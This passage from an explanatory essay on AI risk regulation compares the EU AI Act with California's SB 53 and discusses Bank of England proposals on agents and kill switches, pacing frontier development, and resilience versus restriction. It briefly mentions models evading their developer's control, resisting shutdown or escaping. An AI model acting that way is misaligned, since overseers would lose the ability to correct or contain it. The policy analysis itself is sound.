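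Like the EU's AI Act, banking law puts duties on individual companies, such as requiring extra capital from banks whose failure would do the most damage. But bank regulators also study how banks affect one another. The AI Act provides much less for this kind of study, so the EU's use of the word "systemic" is harmless only if other regulators are doing it.

### California's threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the term "catastrophic risk" and attaches numbers to it.

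| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Term** | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| **Training computation** | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| **Amount of harm** | "Significant impact", with no number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage |
| **Must the harm come from one incident?** | No | Yes |

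Under SB 53, the model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

A global catastrophe, as researchers usually define it, would kill about 16 million times as many people as SB 53's threshold requires. The law's low threshold makes sense because courts and regulators can learn from an incident that kills 60 people. If a rule applied only to existential catastrophes, nobody would be able to enforce it after one happened.

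The single-incident requirement matters more. If an AI system contributed to 1,000 separate accidents that each killed 40 people, 40,000 people would die without any one accident reaching the threshold. SB 53 therefore suits sudden disasters much better than harm that accumulates. Neither law has a separate category for existential risk.

### Preparing for many firms to fail at once

The Bank of England has gone further than most regulators in treating AI as a danger to the whole financial system. In April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it was using simulations to test the risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, told a conference of central bankers that rules written for people might not be enough for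 AI agents. Seers (2026) called this a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said it was probably unrealistic for a person to check everything an agent does. Because trading agents might all react in the same way, she suggested examining whether markets need safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a crash. Developers might also build public aims, such as market stability, into trading agents' goals. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations of what makes agents herd.

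In the short term, Breeden was more worried about cyberattacks. She wanted authorities to assume that simultaneous disruption at several firms is more likely, and to test for it in advance. She asked whether important firms should keep a completely separate backup system, or be able to rebuild their core systems from bare machines. Another possibility was for one bank to take over another's basic services in an emergency, as Ukrainian banks arranged to do in 2022.

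The Bank has not yet turned these proposals and questions into rules. Like deposit insurance, they assume some failures will happen and are meant to keep those failures from stopping everything else.

The Bank already has experience with stress tests that have more than one round, in which firms learn how others have reacted and then respond. Suppose a regulator asks 20 banks what they would do if their main AI model stopped working for three days. Each bank says it would switch to the same rival model, and each seems safe. In the second round, the regulator tells them that the rival has spare capacity for only five banks, so the other 15 have no working plan. Testing each bank separately would have missed this problem.

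A trading halt works because markets can usually close for a few minutes without much harm. The same remedy is dangerous where people need the service continuously. If a bank's AI handled 10,000 payments an hour and its staff could process 1,000 by hand, switching the AI off for a day would leave 216,000 payments waiting. The consequences could be much worse at a hospital or a power grid. A kill switch is therefore most useful where people have kept the skills and equipment to work without the AI.

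Regulators can also supervise suppliers that many firms depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, gives financial supervisors powers over technology companies that are critical to many banks and insurers. This is closer to the financial meaning of systemic risk than the AI Act is, because a supplier can qualify based on how many firms rely on it, even if its technology is simple. But the law covers only finance, and the same model might fail in banks and hospitals at once.

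### Restricting the most powerful models

None of this would do much about a single model that could help someone build a biological weapon or that resisted attempts to shut it down. The usual remedies are to test models before release, protect them from theft and limit their development.

Under the Code of Practice, both the developer and qualified outsiders normally test a model. The outsiders should get enough time, at least 20 working days for most risks, and access to a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code also describes the thieves that developers must guard against, such as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A large country's intelligence service could draw on far greater resources.

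The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is weaker than one people can already download. This is sensible, since guarding the weaker model would achieve little, but it means protection tends to be temporary. Breeden cited evidence that open models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones, and that people can get around their safeguards.

In 2026 some people inside the industry called for limits on the pace of AI development. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown, along with outside evaluators and an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026)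 pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had already put much of this into law.

Amodei set out more detailed proposals in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

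The effect of such a wait would depend on the pace of development. If building the next model took a year, a 75-day wait would lengthen the process by about a fifth. If AI had cut the work to 30 days, the same wait would make it three and a half times as long. The rule would therefore slow companies only a little at today's speeds, and most if AI began to improve itself very quickly, when evaluators would most need the time. It would work only if competitors in other countries accepted something similar or were too far behind to matter.

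David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The criticism has some merit, because if compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $10 billion and 10% of the revenue of one that earned $100 million. Exempting companies with low revenue would help, but it would leave a gap because a small company can also build a dangerous model. Anthropic might benefit from the plan, which is a reason to examine the details carefully but is not evidence that the danger is imaginary.

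### Where the remedies conflict

More suppliers reduce common exposure, but each additional company with a dangerous model gives someone another opportunity to steal or misuse one. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance per year of a long outage, and a tenth of that risk comes from something all suppliers share, such as a cloud service. Suppose also that each has an independent 2% chance per year of letting a dangerous model escape.

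| Number of suppliers | Chance per year that all stop at once | Chance per year that at least one dangerous model escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 18.3% |

In this example, the second supplier removes nearly nine tenths of the risk of a total outage. Further suppliers remove almost none of the remaining risk, because it comes from the shared cloud service, but each one adds to the risk of an escape. The figures are invented, and they ignore the possibility that if one supplier failed, the others couldn't cope with the extra customers. In practice, that possibility might justify having three or four suppliers, but would hardly justify ten.

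The conflict applies mainly to the most capable models. A bank can check payments with a model that can't explain how to make a pathogen. Governments could restrict the few models with dangerous capabilities and encourage many suppliers of weaker ones. This compromise would be harder to maintain if ordinary customers came to need the most capable models, for example to defend against attackers who used them.

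Firms also face a trade-off in how quickly they install security updates. Breeden wants them to move fast, because attackers can study a published update to find the flaw it fixes. But she also mentions the CrowdStrike outage, which a faulty update caused. If every firm installs an update on the first day, one mistake in it can stop them all, but staging the installation over a month leaves the last group exposed to attack for that month.

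Officials might also hesitate to shut down a dangerous model that hospitals and utilities relied on. The decision would be easier if those services could switch to manual operation, so preparing for systemic failure can also help contain a single powerful model.

### Kasirzadeh's two tiers

Kasirzadeh thinks governments need both approaches. For decisive risks, she proposes central control of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation agreements, with international monitoring, strict rules for developers and plans for a joint emergency response. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. They would watch for the combined damage approaching a dangerous level.

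The network would have an advantage over separate regulators because it could combine reports from different sectors. Suppose five sectors each lose 10% of their ability to cope with a shock. Each regulator sees a modest decline and does nothing. But if society needs all five sectors to work together and the losses multiply, it has lost about 41% of its overall capacity, which no regulator could tell from its own report alone.

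The main objection is that nobody knows where the dangerous level lies. Kasirzadeh suggests estimating it from past trends, risk assessments and the views of a wide range of experts, then revising it regularly, but does not attempt this herself. There are also no past global collapses to test a warning sign against.

False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose society is in real danger in one year out of a hundred, and the network raises an alarm in 90% of dangerous years and 10% of safe ones. Only about one alarm in twelve would be genuine. Governments might ignore the network after a few mistakes, or shut down useful services unnecessarily. The proposal is more convincing if an alarm leads first to cheap precautions that would be worth taking anyway, such as testing backup systems.

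### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of the restrictive tier. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology even after it works. They doubt governments could keep powerful AI in a few hands for long. They also think trying would make society more fragile, because many products would depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses. They compare this with the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

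Some people would prefer governments to make society better at withstanding harm, whatever its source. Measures include stronger computer security, better incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and support for institutions such as a free press. These would be useful even if the worst fears about AI turn out to be wrong, because they would also help against accidents and ordinary criminals.

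The main objection to resilience is that some harms may be too fast or too large to withstand. Resilience works best when people can survive a failure and improve their defences before the next one, so it suits a series of small cyberattacks better than an engineered pandemic. It fails if the first disaster is permanent. Defences would also have to improve as fast as dangerous abilities spread. If restrictions limited a weapon to ten groups, and 1,000 equally hostile groups could get it without them, defences would have to stop 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed just to keep the expected harm the same.

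Recent evidence on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about speed is mixed. Breeden cited measurements suggesting that the length of software task the best models can complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and said progress might have sped up further since. But Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what AI can do from how quickly people adopt it. Breeden reported that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, though she added that this could change quickly. A criminal group can also use a model against banks or hospitals that haven't adopted it.
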